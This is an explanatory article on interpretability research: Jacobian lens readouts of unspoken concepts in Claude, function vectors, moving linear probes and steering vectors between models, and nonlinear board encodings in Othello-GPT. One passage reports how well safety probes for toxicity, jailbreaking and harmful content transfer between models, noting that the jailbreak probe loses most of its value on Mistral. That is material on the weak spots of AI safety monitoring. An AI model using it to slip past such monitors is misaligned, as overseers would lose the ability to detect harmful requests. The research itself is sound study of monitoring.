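Swapping the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in an activation turns 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" into 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and leaves everything outside those two directions the same. When a prompt asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, this swap changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

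Swapping a direction could have worked only because the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8". Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. Swapping the concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, as expected if the model uses the concept to work out the answer.

The most relevant case for planning is a rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" before Claude had written any of the second line, which then ended in "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" made the line end in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model was using the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it. The lens had therefore found a planning variable, though the plan was for a single word already in the vocabulary.

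The lens directions account for little of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from about 25 of these directions at a time, the typical number active together. They call the set of vectors that such combinations can produce the *J-space*. The part of an activation inside the J-space explained at most 10% of the variance, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

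That small part nonetheless accounts for most of the effect on the model's reasoning. The researchers averaged activations over many prompts to make vectors for intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each vector in two. Swapping the part inside the J-space, typically 10 to 15% of the vector's variance, changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

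### What the Jacobian lens misses

Since most of the activation lies outside the J-space, a concept's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages broken into lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue. Claude broke its own lines in about the right places, so it must have been tracking their length in some form, yet number tokens were essentially absent from the lens. When they asked how long a line was, the number appeared, and changing it changed the length Claude reported. The same change had no effect on where Claude broke its lines. The length was available to the model in both tasks, but the lens could read it only when the task required stating it or reasoning about it.

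The lens is also limited to single tokens in the vocabulary, so a concept that has no single-token name may show up as scattered fragments or not at all. The list of words doesn't show how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear without any indication that the spider has eight legs. Decoders that answer in sentences can describe such relations, but may invent them. Gurnee and colleagues also found some readouts they couldn't interpret.

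In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers lack content that the model could put into words or hold such content in a format the lens can't read. They did find that the model itself changes at about the depth where the readouts become clear. When they fed in a blend of two country names, early activations reflected the mixture in proportion, while from about 38% of the way through the network they jumped towards one country or the other. That measurement doesn't depend on the lens, so the boundary seems real, but earlier layers could still contain concepts in another format.

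Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic included it in a collection of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. He accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and reports replicating the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, and sees it mainly as a way to generate hypotheses. On some Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the two may be less cleanly separated than in Claude.

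Nanda also points out that versions of the Jacobian lens that count effects only on the current position do just slightly better than the logit lens in the numerical tests. Most of the improvement comes from including later positions, where a concept the model isn't about to mention may still affect what it writes. Correcting for drift in the coordinates probably helps in earlier layers, where Gurnee and colleagues say even the restricted version reads better, but it doesn't explain the whole gain.

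Smaller reproductions have had mixed results. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tried a version of the spider prompt on Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

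The main test in the GPT-2 post was recovering the model's next token, and Gurnee and colleagues also found that their Jacobian lens was the worst at this. The post's other test counts more against the lens, because it also did worse at predicting the next several tokens, where including later positions should help. But neither test measured whether the lens could find unspoken intermediate concepts. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards and unusually well suited to the logit lens, so the result is better evidence about where the Jacobian lens is worth using than about whether it works in large models.

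### Vectors that change behaviour but do not read out

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) starts with function vectors, which are known to affect the output, and tests whether a lens can read the result. A *function vector* represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Nadaf computed each one by averaging a model's activations on 15 prompts that contained worked examples and subtracting the average on 15 prompts without them. Adding the vector to the activation on a new prompt can make the model perform the task without any examples.

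He tested 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, past tenses and reversing the letters of a word, on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. That gave 72 combinations of task and model. Steering counted as successful if, at the best layer and strength, the model gave the right answer more than 10% of the time. The logit lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, the right token was among the top ten in more than 10% of cases.

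In 10 combinations, steering worked although the lens could not read the answer at any layer. Nadaf had expected to find tasks where steering failed and the lens could still read the answer, but there were only 3, all in Mistral. The largest gap between steering accuracy and lens accuracy was 0.91.

Nadaf argues that the vectors encode instructions rather than answers. That would explain why steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the lens could read answers only around layers 28 to 32, and why the vectors decoded to incoherent lists of words even when they steered with more than 90% accuracy. An antonym vector should promote "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big", so no single word would capture its effect. The Jacobian lens might well decode such vectors poorly for the same reason, since averaging over prompts would blur those effects together. However, Gurnee and colleagues cite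 earlier work that did find function vectors interpretable in terms of the vocabulary.

The comparison is less direct than the title suggests. Nadaf measured lens accuracy on activations *without* the function vector, so a low score may just mean that the model hadn't retrieved the answer without it. When he also applied the lens after steering, readability rose by as much as 0.91 in Mistral but hardly changed in Llama and Gemma on the tasks in question. Part of that may be due to scoring. For most tasks, a steered model could give the answer anywhere in its next five tokens, but the lens was scored at a single position. If the model wrote "the" before the answer, steering would count as a success and the lens as a failure.

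Nadaf also used a simplified tuned lens to check whether the lens had failed because of drift. The tuned lens closed only 1 of 14 gaps (he counts 14 for this check and 10 elsewhere in the paper). He takes this to rule out a difference in format between layers. But his translators were *diagonal*, meaning that they could rescale and shift each entry but not mix entries. For an activation with 4,096 entries, that leaves about 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in a full tuned lens.

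A diagonal map cannot undo a rotation. In the two-number example, it could only rescale and shift the first entry, which would not bring that entry any closer to the signal. The check therefore rules out differences of scale and offset, but not a change of basis, which is the kind of drift the matrix *A*ℓ is meant to correct.

Nadaf trained a stronger decoder, a small nonlinear network, on the activations, and it recovered the answers in 5 of the 10 gaps. He concludes that these answers were encoded nonlinearly. But a nonlinear network can also undo a rotation, so the result fits a linear code in an unfamiliar basis just as well. Fitting a full affine map to the same activations would help to distinguish these explanations. If the map recovered the five answers, a change of basis would be enough to explain why the logit lens had missed them.

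## Moving a probe to another or a larger model

The tuned lens can correct for drift between layers because every layer of a model adds to the same running total, which separate models don't share. A linear probe is a list of weights, one for each entry of the activation, and the seventeenth entry in one network has no particular relation to the seventeenth in another. Each network starts from its own random weights, and training only has to make its layers work with one another.

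### Same outputs, different coordinates

A probe trained on one model may not work on another, even if the two models behave identically. Suppose we multiply a model's final (already normalized) activation *h* by an invertible matrix *G*, then multiply the output matrix by *G*⁻¹ to cancel the change. Every output score stays the same, as with the rotated network described earlier, but a probe trained on *h* now receives *Gh* and can give different results.

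The theorem of Lee and Kondor applies to two models whose final activations have the same number of entries, *d*, and whose scores agree for every output on every input. The activations must span all *d* dimensions, and both output matrices must have rank *d*, so that every direction affects some score. Under these conditions, the final activations can differ only by a single invertible matrix *G*, which turns each activation *h* of the first model into the corresponding activation *h*′ of the second.

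To prove this, choose *d* outputs whose rows in the first output matrix are linearly independent, and collect those rows in a square matrix *L*. The rows for the same outputs in the second model form a matrix *L*′, which is also invertible because of the spanning condition. Since the scores agree, *L*′*h*′ = *Lh*, and therefore *h*′ = *L*′⁻¹*Lh*.

Language models turn scores into probabilities, which do not change if every score rises by the same amount. Lee and Kondor obtain the same relation between activations in that case, under a slightly stronger condition on the output matrices. If the output layer also adds constants of its own, the activations may differ by a shift *t* as well:

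*h*′ = *Gh* + *t*.

This determines how a probe must change. Suppose the probe on the first model computes *w*·*h* + *c*. Substituting *h* = *G*⁻¹(*h*′ − *t*) gives a probe on the second model with

*w*′ = (*G*⁻¹)ᵀ*w* and *c*′ = *c* − *w*′·*t*.

Suppose the first model stores a signal *s* and an unrelated quantity *n* as *h* = (*s*, *n*), so a probe with weights (1, 0) reads *s*. The second model stores *h*′ = (2*s* + *n* + 3, *n*). The formula gives the new probe weights (0.5, −0.5) and a constant of −1.5. With *s* = 2 and *n* = 1, the second model's activation is (8, 1). The old probe returns 8, while the new one returns the correct value of *s*, 4 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 2.

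Researchers add a steering vector to an activation to change the model's behaviour. Unlike a probe, this vector is multiplied by *G* when it is moved to the second model, so raising *s* by 1 changes that model's activation by *G* times (1, 0), which is (2, 0). The direction that reads *s* and the direction that changes it coincided in the first model but are now 45 degrees apart. If *G* were a pure rotation, they would still coincide, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose.

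### Where the theorem stops

Two models that always give the same outputs can still differ in their middle layers by more than a change of coordinates. Suppose two networks multiply three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Halfway through, one holds *ab* and *c*, and the other holds *a* and *bc*. Nobody can recover *ab* from the second network's pair. If *a* = 2 and *bc* = 6, for example, *b* might be 2 or 3, so *ab* might be 4 or 6. Lee and Kondor leave the relation between middle layers as an open question and suggest that it may be weaker or only approximate.

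The theorem also cannot apply to models of different widths. If a model meets the spanning and rank conditions, the table of its scores over all inputs and outputs has rank *d*, the model's width. Two such models with the same table must therefore have the same *d*, so a wider model that uses all its dimensions cannot exactly reproduce a narrower one's scores.

Models that differ in ability do not have identical scores. Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version for models of equal width. If the average squared difference between the models' scores is at most ε², some linear map between their activations has an average squared error of at most ε²/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the second model's output matrix. σ measures how strongly the scores respond to the direction that affects them least. The guarantee is weak when the models disagree often, and weakest for directions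 with little influence on the output.

### Probes that do not depend on the basis

A researcher who doesn't know *G* can still choose a family of probes that works in any basis, meaning that if one probe in the family can read a property in one set of coordinates, some probe in the family can read it in any other set. Linear probes meet this requirement, as the formula for *w*′ shows, but probes restricted to a few entries don't, because a change of basis can spread a property stored in one entry across hundreds.

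Lee and Kondor consider families that have a finite number of adjustable weights and whose members can be added and rescaled. They find that, apart from the trivial family that always returns zero, the only ones that pass are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of pairs of entries, which is enough to solve the earlier problem of telling whether two entries are equal. On an artificial version of that problem with 64-dimensional activations, a linear probe scored 50.1% and a quadratic probe scored 100%.

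They also tested the prediction about sparse probes with 20 random affine changes of coordinates. Full quadratic probes adjusted by formula scored almost exactly the same as before. In every case, a probe limited to the 50 products that had mattered most in the original basis did far worse than predicting the average.

A full quadratic probe on 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million weights, so Lee and Kondor used a smaller version with about 12,000, which multiplies two weighted sums of the entries and adds a linear part. They tested it on grammatical agreement between a subject and a verb. The two agree when both are singular or both are plural, so the answer depends on a product of two features, the grammatical number of each word. They first trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties, applied them to both words, and gave the resulting 60 scores to a second probe. They measured success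 by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing).

| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Single product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The single product beat the linear probe by 16.8 to 20.0 points. The full quadratic could express the same rule but overfitted the training data. When the researchers fitted linear and product probes to the raw activations instead of the 60 scores, AUROC was 20 to 32 points lower than with the single product on the scores. A probe from a suitable family can therefore miss a property just because it has too many weights to fit.

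The gain does not show that Pythia represents agreement, because the model never processed the subject and verb of a pair together. Lee and Kondor took the two words from different sentences to avoid a confound. The probe read each word's grammatical number from the activations and made the comparison itself.

### The part of an activation that probes can see

Moving a linear probe between two models does not require aligning everything in them. If each row of a matrix *W* holds the weights of one probe, then moving an activation along any direction *v* with *Wv* = 0 changes none of the probes' scores. Lee and Kondor treat activations that differ only along such directions as the same, and call the resulting space the *probe-visible quotient*. With 11 probes, this quotient reduces an activation with thousands of entries to at most 11 numbers.

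Suppose the probes on two models can produce exactly the same set of scores across all inputs, and neither set of probes is redundant. Lee and Kondor prove that the two quotients are then the same space up to an invertible linear map, whatever else the models contain. Unlike the first theorem, this one also applies to models of different widths.

In their main test, they moved 11 safety probes from Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B. They trained the probes on Qwen with labelled examples, reduced its activations to the quotient, and ran both models on the same unlabelled texts to fit a linear alignment. They then used the probes on Mistral, with labels only to score the result. Other targets included the larger Qwen-2.5-14B and a network with random weights.

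| Property | Qwen-7B (source) | Qwen-14B | Mistral-7B | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The sentiment probe transferred with almost no loss, while the probe for jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) lost most of its value on Mistral. Every probe did better on a Qwen model twice the size of the original than on a Mistral model about the same size as the original. Model family mattered more than size here, although two target models are too few to establish a rule.

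The quotient can also be used to detect properties that the existing probes do not cover. For a new property, Lee and Kondor calculate how much of its probe direction lies within the span of the existing probes. For privacy violations, the fraction was 0.014. Moving that probe to Mistral through the quotient gave an AUROC of 0.677, while aligning the full activations gave 0.929. For sexually explicit content, the AUROCs were 0.777 and 0.903.

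Lee and Kondor regard the lower scores as correct behaviour, because someone without labels for Mistral could not have known that the full alignment would work. That is a reasonable policy for deployment. But Mistral's activations evidently did contain information about privacy violations, and the score was low because the quotient had discarded the relevant directions. Someone using the score to test whether the variable was missing would have got the wrong answer. The warning also missed the worst case in the table, jailbreaking, which had complete coverage because it was one of the 11 probes but still transferred badly.

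### Maps between models and sizes

The theorem's rule for moving a probe uses an exact map, but in practice researchers have to estimate one. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted affine maps in each direction between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer about 44% of the way through each model. They used 12,800 neutral texts, without labels for the properties they would test. Applying a moved probe is equivalent to mapping the new model's activation back into the old model's space and applying the old probe there. A steering vector is moved with the forward map, from the old model to the new one.

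Probes for truthfulness and sentiment that were moved to another model achieved 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. Steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of their effect and did worse than the corresponding probes in 11 of 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker treat this as only a tendency, because nine of the cases were inconclusive by their preset thresholds. They add that imperfect maps may account for part of the loss in steering.

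The maps explained only 13 to 47% of the variance in activations on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The probes could still work because each one depends on the map being accurate along only one direction. The results also extend the evidence to middle layers and to models that behave differently, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, compared models of different sizes from the same family. *Stitching* means running the first part of one model, passing its activation through a fitted map, and finishing the computation in another model. They trained an upward map (smaller to larger model) and a downward map together, with a penalty when a round trip in either direction failed to return the original activation. The table gives the loss in predicting the next token (lower is better).

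| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small into large | Large into small | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

The later layers of a large model never improved on the small model that supplied their input. However, mapping a large model's activation into the smaller space and back preserved it fairly well, raising the loss by 1.4 to 13%. Most of the information the large model needed at that layer therefore fitted into fewer dimensions.

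Chen and colleagues also compared an aligned probe with a refitted one. They trained probes on Pythia 70M, then applied them to Pythia 160M activations mapped into the smaller model's space. Averaged over eight classification datasets, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. This is good evidence that the two models' representations of the properties in those datasets differ mainly in their coordinates. But a probe applied this way cannot detect a variable that the map discards.

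Results for steering vectors were more mixed. In the Gemma pair, Chen and colleagues moved vectors that make a model answer in a particular language. The moved vectors worked nearly as well as the target model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others, and they generally worked better for more common languages. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, also steered Gemma-9B with vectors from Gemma-2B, for example to make it write about dogs. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that vectors for reducing toxic text, moved between models within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, mostly worked about as well as the originals.

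All these transfers needed a fitted map, but closely related models can sometimes do without one. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped steering vectors for mathematical reasoning directly between base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of the same model, and most swaps kept part of the gain. Further training apparently left many of the original directions in place.

### Two games in one network

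Board games let researchers compare representations whose contents are known. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small language models, each on a mix of moves from standard Othello and one variant. In NoMidFlip, a move turns over only the two outermost captured pieces. In DelFlank, captured pieces disappear and the rules for legal moves differ. Iago keeps the standard rules but uses a different token for each square than standard Othello does, so a record of the same game looks completely different.

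For each game, Chawla and colleagues trained linear probes for the contents of the squares, then measured the cosine similarity between matching probes. They also found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of probes.

| Compared with standard Othello | Cosine before rotation | Cosine after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late layers | slightly higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
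| Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Randomized probes | about 0.03 | about 0.68 |

The last row shows that a fitted rotation can make even random sets of directions look similar, because 192 probe directions in a 512-dimensional space leave it so much freedom. An aligned cosine of 0.68 would therefore not be evidence that the sets are similar here, but 0.98 is well above what chance produces.

Chawla and colleagues also tested the match for Iago through the network's predictions, beyond comparing probes. They estimated one rotation from the activations of the two games, pooled across layers. They then gave the network a standard game, rotated its activation at one layer, and checked whether it predicted the right moves in Iago's notation. It did so almost perfectly when the rotation was applied at any layer except the last. Without the rotation, a standard-Othello probe would have been useless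 on Iago, even though the network represented both boards in the same way.

Probes for the DelFlank board failed for a different reason. They were accurate on ordinary DelFlank games, but on move sequences legal under both DelFlank and standard Othello rules, the fifth-layer probe's accuracy fell to about 67%, while the standard-Othello probe reached 99%. Such sequences almost never come from DelFlank after the first dozen moves. The probe and the network were unchanged, so a change of basis between models cannot explain the drop. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network was processing the sequences as standard Othello and that its representation of the DelFlank board had degraded. When they pushed an early layer towards DelFlank, the probe's accuracy recovered to 77%.

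The two games may share a representation largely because one set of weights had to play both. MetaOthello is therefore evidence that a network can reuse a representation across tasks, but it is weaker evidence about whether two separately trained networks would learn the same one.

### Do representations converge with scale?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that well-trained models converge on similar representations. Bello and colleagues offer a linear version for models with the same training data and tokenizer. They suppose that each model stores a projection of one large feature space, so an affine map can connect any two models that use the same features with the same strength. In support, they compared dictionaries of features extracted from Gemma-2B and Gemma-9B and found that a linear map related them more closely than it related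 random matrices of the same size.

Successful probe transfers are also consistent with this account, but the stitching results suggest that the overlap is partial. Chen and colleagues divided features of GPT-2 small into structural features, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, and semantic features, such as one that responds to food. Structural features mostly kept their role in GPT-2 medium, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that a larger model may use its extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while the way it handles basic language structure stays similar. Their classification is noisy because it depends on sentences rewritten by another model.

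Similarity between a small and a large model does not establish convergence with scale, where models become more alike as they grow. The three stitched pairs show no such trend. Passing the small model's activation into the large one raised the large model's loss by 27%, 11% and 39%, with the greatest increase in the largest pair. But the pairs come from different families, and Chen and colleagues stitched the Gemma models at a later relative depth, so this is not good evidence of divergence either.

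### Separating size from everything else

A larger model may differ from a smaller one in several ways, which call for different remedies. It has more dimensions, so a probe trained on the smaller model has the wrong number of weights. It has its own basis, as any separately trained model does. It may also store more features. It may solve the task with a different algorithm, in which case the variable the probe was trained to read may not exist.

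More features don't necessarily make a probe worse. Suppose *m* other features are active, each as strong as the target, along random directions in *d* dimensions. A probe pointed at the target picks up about 1/√*d* from each, with random signs, so the total interference is about √(*m*/*d*). With 64 active features, the interference falls from 0.25 in 1,024 dimensions to 0.125 in 4,096. If the larger model has four times as many active features, the interference stays at 0.25.

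The earlier move from Life to chess changed much besides size. To isolate the effect of size, researchers could train networks of many widths on one task with a known state, such as Othello, keeping the data and depth fixed and stopping each network at the same loss. They would train a probe at one width and then compare three probes at every other width: the original carried over directly, the original applied through a map fitted on unlabelled games, and one refitted with the same number of labels each time.

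| Change in the larger network | Carried-over probe | Aligned probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New basis | Fails | Works | Works |
| More dimensions, same variables | Does not fit | Works | Works |
| Extra features | Does not fit | Reads shared variables but not new ones | Can read both |
| New algorithm without the variable | Does not fit | Fails | Fails |

Training several networks at each width from different random initializations would show how much a probe loses when size does not change. A carried-over probe should fail even between two networks of the same width, so researchers should not attribute its failure to size. To run the carried-over probe at every size, they could keep the width of the layer they read constant and enlarge only the layers around it. The aligned probe would need networks with random weights as a control, because a flexible map can make unrelated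 activations look aligned.

Existing studies have done parts of this experiment. Chen and colleagues compared aligned and refitted probes, but only on one pair of Pythia models. Lee and Kondor refitted probes at three Pythia sizes, and the product probe for agreement improved from 0.901 to 0.955 across those sizes. Pythia models of different sizes also differ in depth and ability, so neither study isolates the effect of width.

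*VERS* (2026) covers a much wider range of sizes. It took a direction from Qwen3-1.7B that makes a reasoning model express less doubt, and used fitted maps to move it into larger Qwen3 models. With the strength tuned for each model, the direction shortened the reasoning at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters. Reading the larger models' activations was harder. The small model had a decoder that described its activations in words and a second network that rebuilt the activations from those descriptions. The rebuilt activations explained 63% of the variance in the small model's own activations, but only 33 to 39% in activations mapped from models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The descriptions of these mapped activations contained little that was specific to the larger model. A decoder refitted to the larger models would show how much of the loss came from the maps and the old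 decoder, and how much from activations that are harder to put into words.

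## Encodings that a linear probe cannot read

A refitted linear probe still computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so it fails if no weighted sum tracks the property. In the Othello network mentioned earlier, for example, linear probes did poorly on the colour of a piece but could read whether it belonged to the player about to move.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello. Each game was a list of the squares where the players had placed their pieces. The training data included neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but the model learned to predict legal next moves, and only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. Working out the board from this list takes some effort, because each move turns over every line of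 opposing pieces that it traps, and a piece can change colour many times.

To find out whether the network tracked the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got 20.4 to 23.1% of squares wrong, depending on the layer. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks with one hidden layer, got as few as 1.7% wrong. When the researchers gave Othello-GPT random weights, the nonlinear probes got more than 25% wrong, so their accuracy evidently depended on something Othello-GPT had learned in training. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

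Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes a neuron that suggested otherwise. It responded to a white piece on D1 and a black piece on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. Since the players alternate, the neuron was tracking whose pieces they were. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore trained linear probes on the same network to classify each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, did the same with an Othello network they had trained. The table gives the range of accuracies across layers. Every probe had "empty" as a third possible answer.

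| Study | Colour, linear probe | Colour, nonlinear probe | Ownership, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 76.9–79.6% | 88.7–98.3% | not reported |
| Nanda and colleagues | 62.2–75.0% | 88.6–98.7% | 90.9–99.6% |
| Hazineh and colleagues | 74.9–75.8% | not reported | 90.8–99.5% |

### Why colour defeats the linear probe

Let *c* be the colour of a piece (+1 for black, −1 for white) and *t* the player about to move (+1 for black, −1 for white). Ownership is then *m* = *ct*, which is +1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Suppose that all four combinations of *c* and *t* are equally common and that the activation has one entry for *m* and one for *t*. Averaging over the four combinations gives

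E[*cm*] = E[*c*²*t*] = E[*t*] = 0
E[*ct*] = E[*m*] = 0.

Colour is therefore uncorrelated with both entries and with every weighted sum of them. A linear probe trained in the usual way, by least squares or logistic regression, gives both entries a weight of zero and guesses. As in the earlier problem of telling whether two entries are equal, the answer lies in their product:

*mt* = *ct*² = *c*.

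For example, a white piece with white to move has *c* = −1 and *t* = −1, so *m* = +1 and the product is −1, as it should be.

If a researcher multiplies each colour label by *t* before training, the target becomes ownership, which a linear probe can read. A quadratic probe, from the family that Lee and Kondor showed to work in any basis, can instead keep colour as its target and learn the product. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probes similarly read ownership and turn from the activation and combined them.

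A linear probe can also read colour if it is trained on only one player's turns. When black is to move, *t* is always +1 and colour equals ownership, but the same probe needs the opposite sign when white is to move. Nanda trained separate linear probes on odd and even moves, and each was nearly perfect on its own moves, with directions that were almost exact opposites. A single probe trained on all the moves has to fit both halves at once, so the opposite weights cancel out. A linear probe that fails on pooled data but works within each group, with reversed weights, is a useful sign of this kind of encoding, though it is hard to know which variable to group by.

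### Why the failed probe still beat chance

The linear probes could score over 75% without reading colour because "empty" was also a possible answer. In Li and colleagues' data, always answering "empty" was right 52.95% of the time. Empty squares are also easy for a linear probe to recognise, because a square outside the centre is occupied if and only if its move appears in the list. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy before the network had finished its first layer.

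A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of every piece should score

52.95% + ½ × 47.05% ≈ 76.5%.

Li and colleagues' linear probes scored 76.9 to 79.6%. If the probes identified every empty square, they correctly classified the colour of only 51 to 57% of the pieces. The slightly lower scores in the other two studies make sense if their samples contained fewer empty squares. For instance, an average of 47% of squares are empty over the first 59 moves of a game without passes, and the same calculation gives 73%.

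The overall accuracy thus combined an easy task, detecting whether a square was occupied, with a hard one, identifying the colour of the piece on it. Scoring occupied squares separately would have shown that the linear probes recovered almost no information about colour.

### What the interventions established

Li and colleagues also tested whether Othello-GPT used its encoding of the board to predict moves. They adjusted an activation by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified a chosen piece as the other colour, repeated this at each later layer, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

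Nanda and colleagues got the same effect as the earlier interventions, which relied on a nonlinear probe, by adding the ownership direction to the activation at every layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no intervention. The earlier experiment had seemed to support a nonlinear code, but it showed only that the network uses its representation of the board, because gradient descent can move an activation along the right direction even if nobody has identified that direction.

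An accurate linear probe doesn't guarantee that the network uses the information at that layer. Hazineh and colleagues found that changing their network's representation of the board worked mostly in the middle layers and had no visible effect in the last two, where the probe was at or near its highest accuracy. In a one-layer network, they could read the board, but changing its representation did not affect the predicted moves in the expected way.

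Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in identifying the board without supervision.

Whether a code counts as nonlinear can depend on which variable a person finds natural. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. That is a nonlinear code for distance, but a linear code for squared distance, the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravity. Computing colour may likewise have been unnecessary for Othello-GPT, since the legal moves depend only on which pieces belong to the player about to move and which belong to the opponent.

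### Distance from a plane

A linear classifier sorts activations by which side of a plane they fall on. A network can instead encode a feature in how far the activation is from a plane, regardless of side. Let *u* be the activation's signed distance from the plane, and suppose the feature is present when *u* is close to zero. If each value of *u* is as common as its negative, *u* is uncorrelated with the feature, but *u*² is correlated with it.

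A puzzle for people learning interpretability uses a small text classifier that recognises eight properties of a text, such as whether it contains a question or mentions food. One solver trained linear and nonlinear probes on a hidden layer with 64 entries. For seven of the properties, both kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.995. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.487 and the nonlinear probe 0.987.

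The network had stored "country" on the same axis as "food". The sign of the position along that axis showed whether the text mentioned food, and a position close to zero meant that it mentioned a country. The square of the position alone predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976. The two properties were statistically independent in the texts, so the network was not relying on countries and foods occurring together. The puzzle shows that a network can use such a code and still classify accurately, but it provides little evidence about how often networks adopt one when nobody is designing a puzzle.

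A quadratic probe can recover a distance code and help to identify its shape. It computes a score

*s*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Ax* + *w*·*x* + *b*,

where *A* is a symmetric matrix. The eigenvectors of *A* are the axes along which squared position affects the score, and the eigenvalues show how strongly and in which direction. A single dominant eigenvalue points to distance from a plane, while several large ones with the same sign point to distance from a centre. In the puzzle, one eigenvalue was more than three times as large as any other, and its axis had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the direction for "food". (Lee and colleagues list a related code that Walker and colleagues found in GPT2-Large and the image model DINOv2, which represent certain features by their affinity to a central point.)

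The eigenvalues don't always distinguish a distance code from a parity code like the one for colour. If *m* and *t* are both ±1, then *m* + *t* is 2 or −2 for a black piece and 0 for a white one, so distance from zero along that axis also gives the colour. It therefore helps to check whether the hidden property is a logical combination of others that a linear probe can read. The puzzle's solver compared "country" with three such combinations for every pair of the other properties. The best of the 63 combinations matched only 51% of the time, which ruled out a parity code of that kind.

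### Circles for dates and numbers

Networks can arrange repeating quantities in a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circular representations of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as finding which day comes a given number of days after another.

Suppose a network stores the day *k*, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, as the two numbers

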